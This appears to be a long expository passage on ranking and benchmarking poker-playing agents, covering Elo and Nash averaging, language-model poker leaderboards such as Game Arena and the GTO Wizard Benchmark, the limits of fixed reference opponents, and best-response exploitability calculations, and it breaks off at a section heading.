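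Total bankroll and the runoff measure different kinds of strength, so neither ranking is more correct than the other. Total bankroll is the better guide if the agent will later face a similar mixture of opponents, including weak ones. The runoff is better for finding an agent that other entrants can't beat.

### Elo ratings and copied entrants

Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess and give each player a single number. If agents i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted chance that i beats j is

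1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

The Elo system predicts that a player has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent and a 91% chance of beating one rated 400 points lower. After each game, the player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. Elo uses only who won, so a poker leaderboard based on it ignores how many chips changed hands.

Elo assumes that skill is transitive, which is one of two problems that Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. If A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, Elo predicts that A is even more likely to beat C. In rock-paper-scissors, three players who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

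Such cycles also occur between serious programs. In published Go results, a version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time. The policy-network version won every game against the program Zen, but Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three, gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

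The other problem is that copies of a player distort the ratings. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) gives the basic example, in which adding scissors players to a tournament raises rock's rating. Suppose paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, each 99% of the time. With one of each, all three ratings are equal. Add a second scissors player, and fitted Elo ratings put rock about 180 points above paper. The ratings then predict that rock will beat paper 74% of the time, although it actually wins 1% of the time.

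Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a multidimensional version of Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles. It predicted the right favourite in all three Go pairings. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that the ratings can still be manipulated by adding copies of a player.

### Nash averaging

To deal with copies, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging*. It uses the competition's results as the payoffs in a two-player zero-sum game, where each player chooses an entrant, either directly or at random with any probabilities they like. This game has an equilibrium, a mixture of entrants that no other choice can beat on average. An agent's score is its average result against this mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly across entrants.

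In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium gives each player a weight of one third. If a second scissors player is added, the two scissors players get one sixth each, rock and paper stay at one third, and every agent still scores zero. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* used this method to choose a fixed set of test opponents from ten previously trained teams.

Balduzzi and colleagues worked with the odds of winning, but the calculation works equally well with chips. In the 2006 field, Hyperborean beat every other agent, so the equilibrium gives it all the weight. Each other agent's score is therefore its result against Hyperborean, which was −0.05 for BluffBot, −0.41 for Teddy and −0.72 for Monash. Entering more copies of Teddy would not change these scores.

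The 2006 results show the method's drawbacks. Teddy ranks above Monash despite losing to it by 1.17 sb/hand, because the method ignores that match. Nash averaging would have judged the 2006 agents on one opponent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* makes a similar objection about tests made up of many tasks, where Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks despite having a great deal of data.

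Scores can also jump after a small change in the results, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. BluffBot lost to Hyperborean by 0.05 sb/hand. If it had won by 0.001, Hyperborean, BluffBot and Teddy would have formed a cycle and all three would have scored zero. Teddy would have risen from −0.41 to a tie for first place, although it did not play in that match.

Adding a copy of an existing agent does not change the scores, but adding a different kind of agent can change them substantially. BluffBot, Monash and Teddy all score zero when Hyperborean is absent, but their scores are up to 0.67 apart once it enters. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the method is only as good as its data, that users may have good reason to disagree with the weights it assigns, and that its adversarial approach will not suit every purpose. For poker, the last point matters most when measuring exploitation, because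 once the equilibrium puts all its weight on one strong agent, an adaptive agent gets no credit for what it wins from any other agent.

### Ballots instead of chips

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* treats each task or opponent as a voter that ranks the agents, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. Only the order in each ranking counts, so one very weak opponent can't outweigh several strong ones by losing a huge number of chips.

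In 2006, for example, each entrant's ballot could rank the agents by how much they won from that entrant, with zero for a match against itself. Teddy's ballot would put Monash first and Hyperborean second. The other three ballots would put Hyperborean above Monash, so Hyperborean would win that comparison three votes to one, regardless of how much Teddy lost.

Copies remain a problem, because each copy of Teddy gets its own vote. With three Teddys, Hyperborean and Monash would tie at three votes each, and a fourth Teddy would put Monash ahead. Some voting rules protect against copies of a candidate, but when the opponents are also the voters, someone still has to decide how many votes a group of near-identical programs should have.

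### Kaggle Game Arena

These problems also arise in contests between language models, where the organisers usually choose the entrants. In February 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle added heads-up no-limit hold'em to Kaggle Game Arena, a platform on which language models play games against each other (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). The top eight models on the poker leaderboard played a three-day knockout tournament.

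A knockout measures skill poorly because one unlucky match can eliminate the best player. A model with a 70% chance of winning each match would win three rounds in a row only about a third of the time. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the brackets are for the public and bases its analysis on matches between every pair of models.

Ten models from five companies took part in that analysis. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000, with stacks of 100 big blinds that reset after every hand. The hands were played in blocks of 100, and each duplicate match consisted of two separate blocks with the same cards and the seats swapped. Within a block, the models could read the history of earlier hands, including both players' hole cards, but this history did not carry over to the next block. The models were prompted to play an equilibrium strategy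 by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent. The main score was total bankroll, in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Win rate (bb/100) | Hands in which it chose to put in money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% |
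| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90% |

With 180,000 hands per model, luck is much less of a problem than it was on PokerBattle.ai. GPT-5.2's 95% interval does not overlap o3's or that of any model below Grok 4. But these intervals show only how much the scores might change with other cards against the same nine opponents, not how much they might change with different opponents.

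GPT-5.2 would probably still rank first after such a change. It won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each of the other models. If it also won chips from each of them, it would win a runoff, and Nash averaging would give it all the weight.

Grok 4's third place is much less secure. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, and won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the competition. GPT-5 mini's losses equaled about two thirds of what the six profitable models together won overall, so a model's result against GPT-5 mini could greatly affect its score.

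Suppose Grok 4 won 170 bb/100 from GPT-5 mini. Its nine win rates add up to 9 × 27.1 = 244, so it would have averaged (244 − 170)/8, or about 9 bb/100, against the other eight models. If Claude Opus 4.5 won 95 bb/100 from GPT-5 mini, as the average opponent did, it would have averaged 8 against the rest. Excluding GPT-5 mini would then leave Grok 4 and Opus almost level.

Some head-to-head results also don't match the ranking. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin but won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and 65% against Gemini 3 Pro. o3 finished 12 bb/100 ahead of Opus, but each won 42% of its matches against GPT-5.2, so part of the gap must come from how much they won from weaker models.

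### The Vals poker benchmark

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) compares 17 models over 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em, with ten models at each table. A game lasts 100 hands. Each model starts with 100 big blinds, carries its stack from hand to hand, and sits out the rest of the game if it runs out of chips.

Vals AI ranks the models in each game by their final chips and the order in which they went broke, then feeds these rankings into TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft that is related to Elo. TrueSkill can handle games with many players, and it represents each player's skill by a mean and an uncertainty. An average player has a rating of 1,000 on Vals AI's scale.

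In the December 2025 results, GPT-5.2 came first with 1131.8, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1090.3 and Gemini 3 Flash came third. With TrueSkill's usual settings, a lead of 41.5 points means GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek in about 57% of games. These ratings mostly measure how often one model finishes above another, so a model that finishes first by a single chip gets the same credit as one that wins every chip.

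The ratings depend partly on which models compete. Ten models set the scale by playing 10,000 hands against each other, in games that combined ten sets of cards with ten seating plans. A model added later plays at least 50 games against opponents that Vals AI draws partly at random from the rated models. The draw favours opponents with uncertain ratings. It also favours those with ratings close to the new model's, but only slightly, because a difference of 100 points lowers an opponent's selection score by just 8%. Two new models can therefore earn their ratings against different opponents.

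Vals AI reuses a fifth of the sets of cards and puts the new model in an earlier model's seat, which makes the comparison more direct. The other players' bets may still change as soon as the new model acts differently. At a table of ten, a model's result also depends on who sits next to it and who wins a weak player's chips first.

Like Elo, TrueSkill has difficulty with cycles because it reduces each model to one level of skill. It also does not correct for models that play alike. If Vals AI added five models that played just like Llama 4 Maverick, which entered many pots but seldom bet, any model that was especially good at beating that style would rise in the ranking.

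Both benchmarks rank GPT-5.2 first, which makes that result more convincing, but they disagree about other models. DeepSeek V3.2 was well above average on the Vals benchmark and lost money in Game Arena. Gemini 3 Flash came third on the Vals benchmark and sixth in Game Arena. The benchmarks may disagree partly because they tested different sets of models, but the number of players at the table may also matter. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at Vals AI's tables with a cautious style, and folding most hands is correct at a table of ten. Game Arena is heads-up, where a cautious player gives up too many blinds, and Gemini 3 Flash played fewer hands there than any model except Gemini 3 Pro.

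### Leaderboards that keep changing

One way to avoid these arguments is not to produce a single ranking. *Poker Arena* (2026) had seven language models play 50 tournaments and scored them on nine aspects of their play. Four of the seven led on at least one aspect. The tournaments had only 1,000 hands in total, though, so the number of leaders may partly reflect luck.

Most leaderboards will probably go on publishing one ranking, but their models come and go throughout the year, a problem the Annual Computer Poker Competition did not have. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list this among Game Arena's limitations. When a company withdraws an old model, new models can no longer play it, so total-bankroll scores from before and after the withdrawal are averages over different sets of opponents. If Game Arena dropped GPT-5 mini, most of the remaining models' win rates would fall even though none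 had become worse at poker.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system for continuously ranking language models across ten games. The system schedules fewer matches between models whose order is already clear, which saved about 62% of the games. It reduces every result to a comparison between two models and fits ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo. Each type of game has equal weight, so a fast game that produces many results can't dominate the ranking.

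If a poker ranking ignored the size of wins, Grok 4 would probably lose its third place, since it had a losing or level record against most of its opponents. Such a ranking would also remove the reward for taking more chips from a weak player than others do, which the bankroll event was designed to measure. Even when the games are balanced, a company that submits four similar models to the leaderboard gives every rival four chances to gain or lose from the same style of play.

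## Scoring against a weak or fixed opponent

A leaderboard could avoid the problem of a changing field by having every agent play the same fixed opponent, R. If agent A wins more per hand against R than agent B does, written u(A, R) > u(B, R), people usually infer that A is the stronger player, meaning that it would beat B or do better than B against most other opponents.

### What the inference assumes

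This follows only if the gap between the two scores is larger than luck could produce. Because the scores come from separate matches, luck in either match affects the gap. If each score has a standard error of 0.03 small bets per hand, the standard error of the gap is about 0.042.

A and B must also have played the same version of R under the same conditions, including the stack sizes and what each side could remember. If R learns during A's match and nobody resets it, B faces a different opponent.

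Finally, the comparison assumes that whatever wins chips from R also wins chips from other opponents. A tester can check the luck and the conditions from the match records, but not this assumption, because A and B played only R. It can be completely false. If R always plays rock, paper scores +1 per round and scissors scores −1, yet scissors beats paper every time. Playing more rounds against R would only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

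### A program that always calls

Billings describes a round-robin from 2004 in which seven programs played heads-up limit hold'em, with at least 40,000 hands in each match. Always Call and Always Raise ignore their cards. Jagbot plays a sensible static strategy based on formulas. Hobbybot adapts slowly, and a hobbyist wrote it specifically to exploit Poki's flaws in heads-up play. Poki was the strongest known program at ten-player tables, but its designers had not built it for two players. The other two were Sparbot, which approximates an equilibrium, and the adaptive Vexbot.

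The table gives the winnings of the program in each row, in small bets per hand. Each of the five serious programs beat every program listed below it.

| Program | Always Call | Always Raise | Vexbot | Sparbot | Hobbybot | Poki | Jagbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vexbot | +1.042 | +2.983 | – | +0.052 | +0.349 | +0.601 | +0.477 |
| Sparbot | +0.474 | +1.354 | −0.052 | – | +0.033 | +0.093 | +0.059 |
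| Hobbybot | +0.044 | +0.463 | −0.349 | −0.033 | – | +0.287 | +0.099 |
| Poki | +0.510 | +2.139 | −0.601 | −0.093 | −0.287 | – | +0.149 |
| Jagbot | +0.597 | +1.599 | −0.477 | −0.059 | −0.099 | −0.149 | – |

A tester who had only the Always Call column would rank Vexbot first, followed by Jagbot, Poki, Sparbot and Hobbybot. In five of the six pairs among the last four, this ranking puts the loser of the head-to-head match above the winner.

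Each result has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Against Always Call, Poki's lead of 0.036 over Sparbot could easily be luck, but Jagbot's lead of 0.123 over Sparbot is about three standard errors. Sparbot beat Jagbot head to head by about two standard errors. Hobbybot and Poki are the clearest case, since Poki won 0.466 more than Hobbybot from Always Call but lost to Hobbybot by 0.287, and both figures are around ten standard errors.

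Always Call never folds, so every river bluff against it loses the whole bet. A near-equilibrium program such as Sparbot still bluffs, because its strategy does not depend on the opponent.

Such a program also misses profitable bets with middling cards. Betting a hand with a 60% chance of beating the caller's cards gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 small bets, but a cautious player would check it against a good opponent, who might call only with a better hand. The ideal strategy against Always Call is therefore to bet every hand that is more likely to win than lose, and never bluff. Against a player who notices, that strategy would soon stop making money, because the player would fold weaker hands.

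### What weak opponents are good for

Weak opponents are still useful for finding faults in a new agent. An agent that can't clearly beat Always Call probably has one, such as misjudging which hand wins or misreading its seat, and the match takes minutes if the agent is fast. Hobbybot's +0.044 would have been a reason to check for faults. Its code may have worked as intended, but its author had designed it for a very different opponent.

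Fixed opponents are also good for measuring exploitation, because a tester can calculate the most that anyone could win from them. According to Billings, only Vexbot came close to the theoretical maximum against Always Call and Always Raise, even though both are perfectly predictable. Sparbot, an equilibrium program, won about 45% as much as Vexbot from each of them. An equilibrium program can therefore beat every opponent below it in the table and still win less than half of the available money.

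A large win against a weak opponent does not prove that the winner adapted. Jagbot, which never adapts, won more from Always Call than Poki did, even though Poki models its opponents. A programmer who knew the opponent would be Always Call could write a static strategy that matched Vexbot's +1.042. Vexbot's result is more impressive because the same program also came close to the maximum against Always Raise and won more than any other program against each of the remaining opponents.

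### A reference close to equilibrium

Using a much stronger R removes some of these problems. Ranking the other four serious programs by their results against Sparbot gives the order Vexbot, Hobbybot, Jagbot, Poki. Only Jagbot and Poki are in the wrong order, and the gap between their scores is small enough to be luck.

The GTO Wizard Benchmark of March 2026 applies this idea to language models. Its reference opponent, GTO Wizard AI, approximates an equilibrium and beat Slumbot in 2022 by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) over 150,000 hands. Each model played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against it, and Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results. In raw chips, GPT-5.4 won 29 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.6 won 21, but both had losing scores after the correction.

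| Agent | Corrected win rate (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 |
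| Always check or call | −241.0 | 13.4 |

The standard errors here come from the detailed results. Provost and colleagues' summary table gives errors about twice as large for some agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4, apparently because it mixes one and two standard errors. Using the smaller errors, the result of a corrected hand varies by about 3 big blinds for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 for GPT-4, half of what the summary table implies.

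### Why folding every hand beats GPT-4

Folding every hand loses at most the blinds, or 75 bb/100, and the actual loss is smaller because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first when it has the small blind. Ignoring hands in which GTO Wizard AI just calls, a loss of 64.6 bb/100 means that it folded about 14% of its small blinds. The company could check the benchmark by comparing that figure with how often its program actually folds.

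GPT-4 played many of its hands, and with stacks of 200 big blinds it could lose far more than a blind in any of them. Losing one more full stack every 280 hands would account for its entire deficit to the folding agent. Some of its mistakes were basic. Holding a king and a four on a board with a two, a six and three fives, it reasoned that the board showed five of a kind and that the hand would probably be a draw.

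But GPT-4 would almost certainly beat the folding agent head-to-head. The folding agent loses half a big blind every time it has the small blind, and a full big blind whenever it has the big blind and GPT-4 raises. GPT-4 only needs to play some of its own small blinds to come out ahead. The benchmark correctly shows that GPT-4 loses more to GTO Wizard AI than the folding agent does, but that doesn't make folding the stronger strategy.

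Provost and colleagues order their published ranking by the lower end of each agent's 95% interval, so the folding agent ranks above Grok 4 despite having a slightly worse score. Folding gives very consistent results, so its interval is narrow. Grok 4 could overtake it by playing more hands at the same win rate, which would narrow its interval.

In Kaggle Game Arena, Grok 4 won 27 bb/100 against nine other language models, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15. Against GTO Wizard AI, however, Gemini 3 Pro finished 30 bb/100 ahead of Grok 4, a gap of more than three standard errors. The two tests used different prompts and stack sizes, which may explain part of the reversal, and playing style is another likely reason. Grok 4 chose to put money into 92% of its hands in Game Arena, compared with 55% for Gemini 3 Pro. Entering so many pots can win money from opponents who fold too often, but it loses money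 against an opponent who doesn't.

### The mistakes that a static opponent misses

GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponent. Provost and colleagues therefore say the benchmark measures expected-value mistakes, which lose money even against a static equilibrium player, but not frequency mistakes, where a player takes a sound action too often or too rarely.

Suppose a player on the river holds a bluff-catcher. The opponent has bet $20 into a pot of $80, and exactly one in six of these bets is a bluff, so calling breaks even. A player who always calls, one who always folds and one who tosses a coin will therefore get the same average score from this decision.

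The equilibrium player calls 80% of the time. At that rate a bluff earns 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 20 = 0, so the opponent gains nothing by bluffing more. If the player always folds, every bluff wins $80, and an observant opponent will bluff constantly. If the player always calls, the opponent can stop bluffing and win $20 from each bet with a good hand. GTO Wizard AI would keep bluffing at the same rate in both cases.

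The language models probably make many mistakes of this kind. Provost and colleagues found that the models mix their actions far less than GTO Wizard AI does, so an observer could often work out their cards from their bets. The researchers think the models are likely to be highly exploitable. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 does not include the extra money an opponent could win by adjusting to these habits.

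An agent also gains nothing by modelling such a reference opponent. Nobody can beat an exact equilibrium strategy in the long run, so an agent that learned exactly how R plays could at best break even, as a static equilibrium agent would. Trying to exploit R can even lower the score. If R happens to bluff several times in a row, an agent may conclude that it bluffs too much and start calling with hands that rarely win. GTO Wizard AI only approximates an equilibrium, so an agent may be able to win a little from it, but probably not much.

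The same difficulty affects an honours thesis from NYU Shanghai, in which Li (2026) tests CEO-Poker against Slumbot. CEO-Poker models its opponent and shifts between a safe strategy and an exploitative one. It did not beat Slumbot, but Slumbot plays close to equilibrium and so leaves such an agent little to exploit. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the modelling works.

Provost and colleagues want to add opponent modelling to the benchmark so that it can also detect frequency mistakes, which would make it a better test of exploitability. The change would also make R an adaptive agent, so two models would face the same opponent only if the company reset R before each match.

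### A closed reference

GTO Wizard AI is a company's private program. Researchers can play against it over the internet, but can't inspect its strategy, run it on their own machines or calculate how much it could lose. They also have to rely on the company for the luck-corrected scores, because the correction uses the program's own action probabilities.

GTO Wizard also intends to keep improving its agents, so its *AI Poker Leaderboard* has a column for the version each entrant played. This column is essential because if a model lost 16 bb/100 to one version and a newer model lost the same amount to a stronger version, the newer model might be the better player. According to the page in June 2026, no major language model had won.

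### PokerSkill and the comparison with Slumbot

The best result published by then came from *PokerSkill* in May 2026. It guides a language model with rules written by experienced poker players. Before each decision, ordinary code sorts the model's hand into one of 23 classes and the betting into one of about 60 patterns. It then selects the relevant advice and gives the model a short list of sensible actions. To limit reckless play, each hand also has a budget for how much betting it justifies.

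In one example, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs and had missed its straight draw by the river. It could check, make a small bet or make a large bluff. It bluffed 21 big blinds into a pot of 28, reasoning that checking would almost never win.

The table compares results against GTO Wizard AI with and without this help, in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Agent | With PokerSkill | With an ordinary prompt |
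|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | −20.4 ± 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | −17.0 ± 2.8 |
| The rules alone, without a language model | −13.2 ± 1.9 | – |
| Slumbot | – | −19.4 ± 4.1 |

*PokerSkill* describes its ± figures as single standard errors in one place and 95% intervals in another. If they are standard errors, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are each more than two standard errors, but the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 is only a little over one and could be luck.

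A program that used only the rules, always taking the first action on the list, did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. This avoids many expensive mistakes but makes the program very predictable, so an opponent with the published code could work out what each bet means. That predictability doesn't affect its score against GTO Wizard AI, which doesn't look for such patterns.

*PokerSkill* also says that its agents outperform Slumbot, citing their smaller losses to GTO Wizard AI. It acknowledges that the comparison is indirect, since its agents never played Slumbot. With GPT-5.5, the gap of 13.7 bb/100 is about three standard errors, so luck is not the main problem. But GTO Wizard AI may have changed between 2022, when Slumbot played it, and April and May 2026, when the PokerSkill agents did.

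It is also doubtful that an agent is better than Slumbot just because it loses less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot does. By that measure, GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt would be stronger than Slumbot, and so would the rules alone. Slumbot uses a strategy prepared in advance for a limited set of bet sizes. Provost and colleagues say this leaves it open to exploitation, and some of its losses to GTO Wizard AI may come from bets outside that set. A language model that never makes those bets would not win that money from Slumbot, and might even lose to it.

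A direct match against Slumbot would settle the question, but its server does not correct for luck. *PokerSkill* estimates that matching the precision of its 5,000 luck-corrected hands would take 150,000 uncorrected ones, at a cost of $10,500 to $45,000 per configuration. That is a good reason not to test every model this way, but the rules alone require no paid model and could play Slumbot for almost nothing. If they lost, the indirect comparison would have failed in their case.

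### When the best model depends on the opponent

Using several reference opponents is a partial remedy. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026, ICLR) tested eight language models against four conventional programs at limit hold'em and Leduc poker, a related game with a six-card deck. Three of the programs were trained by reinforcement learning (NFSP, DQN and DMC). The fourth approximated an equilibrium, using CFR+ in Leduc and its neural-network counterpart, DeepCFR, in limit hold'em.

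The table gives the total chips won over 100 hands of limit hold'em with a big blind of two chips. Each pair played 50 deals twice, once from each seat. ToolPoker, Dai and colleagues' agent, is a small language model trained to consult a poker solver before it acts.

| Agent | Against NFSP | Against DQN | Against DMC | Against DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +43 | 0 | −24 | −205 |
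| o4-mini | −105 | +111 | −58 | −117 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +6 | −53.5 | −73.5 | −57.5 |
| ToolPoker | +60.5 | +63 | +61.5 | −5 |

Of the eight models without a solver, o4-mini did best against DQN but second worst against NFSP. GPT-4.1-mini did best against NFSP and DMC, and Qwen2.5-72B lost least to DeepCFR. A researcher using only one of these opponents could have ranked any of these three models first, depending on the opponent.

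But luck might have produced the same pattern. With a standard deviation of 6 small bets per hand, a total over 100 hands typically varies by about 120 chips. Swapping seats reduces this, perhaps to about 50 chips if the players have similar styles. Most of the gaps in the table are too small to interpret, and even the reversal in o4-mini's results is only suggestive.

ToolPoker nearly drew against DeepCFR, and against CFR+ in Leduc, where it lost 3 chips. This is expected, because Dai and colleagues trained it to follow the same kind of solver, and two copies of one strategy break even on average. The near-draws mainly confirm that ToolPoker consults the solver reliably. Dai and colleagues attribute the small losses to occasional errors in doing so.

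In Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 chips from NFSP and 60.5 from DQN, while ToolPoker won 11.5 and 18. Against CFR+, ToolPoker lost 3 and GPT-4.1-mini lost 24. As in the 2004 results, the sounder player won less from weaker opponents. But a single hand of Leduc can be worth as much as 14 chips, so a few hands could explain the gaps.

### Tuning an agent to its reference

The results mislead more when a developer builds an agent for one particular opponent. In *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson (2007) collected hands from a program, built a model of its play from them, and computed the best response to that model. He describes such counter-strategies as "brittle" because they can lose to other opponents. A best response exploits every mistake in the model, even when doing so makes it vulnerable to opponents who play differently.

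In the 2004 table, for example, Hobbybot won 0.287 small bets per hand from Poki, the program it was meant to beat, while Sparbot won 0.093. If Poki had been the reference opponent, Hobbybot would have looked about three times as good as Sparbot. But Hobbybot lost 0.349 to Vexbot, while Sparbot lost 0.052, and Hobbybot won less than a tenth as much as Sparbot from Always Call.

People can also specialise against a particular opponent. A later version of Vexbot won 0.145 small bets per hand from Sparbot, more than three times as much as a world-class player had won. Billings, a researcher who had helped to build Sparbot, did better than either. Ranking the three by these scores would put Billings first and the world-class player last. Billings did not rank them this way, and wrote in the same thesis that programs had not yet surpassed all human players.

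An agent can become tuned to R without anyone intending it. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions against Slumbot, for 10,000 hands each, and keeps the one with the highest score. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, each score has a standard error of 13 bb/100, and the best of the 20 will on average appear about 24 bb/100 better than it is. Replaying the winner with new cards removes this error. But if the versions really differ, the team may also have selected the one that best suits Slumbot's weaknesses. That version will go on beating Slumbot with new cards, so the team needs new opponents to detect the problem.

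Slumbot is especially vulnerable to agents trained to exploit its weaknesses. It plays a static strategy, and its creator, Eric Jackson, opened it to the public over the internet in 2021. Developers can play it as often as they like, find a bet size it handles badly and train their agents to use it. The agents' scores against Slumbot would then rise for years while they became no better against other opponents.

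Scores against Slumbot from different projects are also hard to compare. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent*, which collects such scores, lists PokerGPT first at 15.8 bb/100, ReBeL at 4.5 and Baby Tartanian8 at 3.6. PokerGPT's score has a 95% interval of ±4.9 from 10,000 hands. With the usual variation in winnings and no correction for luck, the interval would be about ±25, so either the score was corrected or the interval is too narrow. Baby Tartanian8 won its competition in 2016, five years before the public server opened, and may have faced a different version of Slumbot. Without those details, the list is weak evidence that PokerGPT is the strongest of the three.

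Johanson's remedy was to seek robust counter-strategies, which compromise between exploiting the expected opponent and staying safe against others. He also tested teams of strategies on both training and held-out opponents. Anyone who reports a score against Slumbot could do the same by setting aside a few opponents until development is finished.

### Why testers still use fixed opponents

Despite these faults, a fixed opponent allows comparisons across years. Someone who tests a new model in 2028 can compare its result directly with GPT-5.3's −16 bb/100 if GTO Wizard still offers the same version of its program. Game Arena's scores can't be compared this way once the field has changed. A fixed opponent is also good for measuring a single agent's progress. When Vexbot's win rate against the static Sparbot rose from 0.052 to 0.145, the improvement had to come from Vexbot, although it may have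 improved only against Sparbot.

Scoring against a fixed opponent is also much cheaper than a round-robin. Provost and colleagues spent $5,208 on 14 language models, each of which played one match. In a round-robin, each model would have played 13 matches, and the whole tournament would have cost about $68,000 for the same number of hands per match. Those hands would also have been less informative, because AIVAT could not have used either player's action probabilities. Adding another model to the benchmark takes one match, compared with 14 in the round-robin.

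The low cost matters most to people outside the large laboratories. Playing 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 Nano cost $3.27, and a student who writes their own program can play as many without paying for a language model. *PokerSkill* argues that a weaker opponent would reveal less about how well language models can play.

These advantages last only while the reference opponent remains available. A company can withdraw or replace its program, and a researcher can shut down a server. The simplest opponents last longest. Anyone can write Always Call in a few lines of code, so a limit hold'em agent built today can still be compared with Jagbot's score of +0.597 from 2004.

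## Scoring against the worst possible opponent

A fixed reference opponent wins chips only from the mistakes its strategy happens to exploit. A tester can instead look for the best response, the opponent that would win the most from the agent under test. The best response is different for each agent. In heads-up poker with alternating seats, the amount the best response wins per hand is the agent's exploitability.

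### A best response in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work out by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call or fold. If neither folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose a timid agent bets and calls only with the king. An attacker knows this strategy but can't see the agent's card. When the attacker acts first, its average results in chips are:

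| Attacker's card | Bet | Check, then fold to a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.5 | −1 |
| Queen | −0.5 | 0 |
| King | +1 | +1 |

An attacker with the jack is equally likely to face a queen or a king. A bet wins one chip when the agent folds the queen and loses two when it calls with the king, for an average of −0.5. Checking always loses the chip the attacker has already put in the pot. If the attacker could see the agent's card, it would bluff against the queen and give up against the king, for an average of zero. But a best response can use only what a player at the table would know, so it must make the same choice against both cards.

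The best choices average (−0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/6 of a chip per hand. In the other seat, the attacker does better because the agent acts first, and a check rules out the king. The attacker folds to every bet and bluffs with the jack after every check. It breaks even with the jack and the queen and wins one chip with the king, for an average of 1/3. The agent's exploitability is the average over the two seats, which is 1/4 of a chip per hand. (OpenSpiel reports the sum over the two seats, called NashConv, so *StratFormer* halves its figures.)

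All of the timid agent's errors are frequency mistakes, so a test against a static equilibrium opponent would give it a perfect score.

### Making the calculation feasible for limit hold'em

A computer does the same calculation by working backwards from every possible end of a hand. At each ending, it weights the cards the agent could hold by the probability that the agent would have played that way with them. At each of the attacker's decisions, it keeps the action with the highest total. At the agent's decisions and the deals, it adds up the totals from the branches.

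The program that computes an agent's worst possible opponent, called the best response, needs the agent's complete strategy. For a neural network, a tester can get this by querying the network at every decision a player could face, as *NashDreamer* (2026) describes. Leduc poker has only 936 such decisions, and computing the best response to a stored strategy takes 30 microseconds. Heads-up limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 game states, and going through them all would take about ten years at three billion states per second.

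Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made the calculation feasible with four changes:

- The program follows only the public events, meaning the bets and shared cards, and handles all of a player's possible private hands together (up to 1,326). It can then look up the agent's strategy once and reuse the answer for every hand the attacker might hold. The group estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
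- At a showdown, the program sorts the hands by strength and goes through the list once, instead of comparing every pair of hands. This was 7.7 times faster.
- Deals that differ only in their suits count as one deal, as long as the agent plays them the same way. This made the tree of public events 21.5 times smaller.
- The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces that can run on different processors.

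The calculation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. None of these changes is an approximation, so the result is exact.

### What the 2010 competition agents could lose

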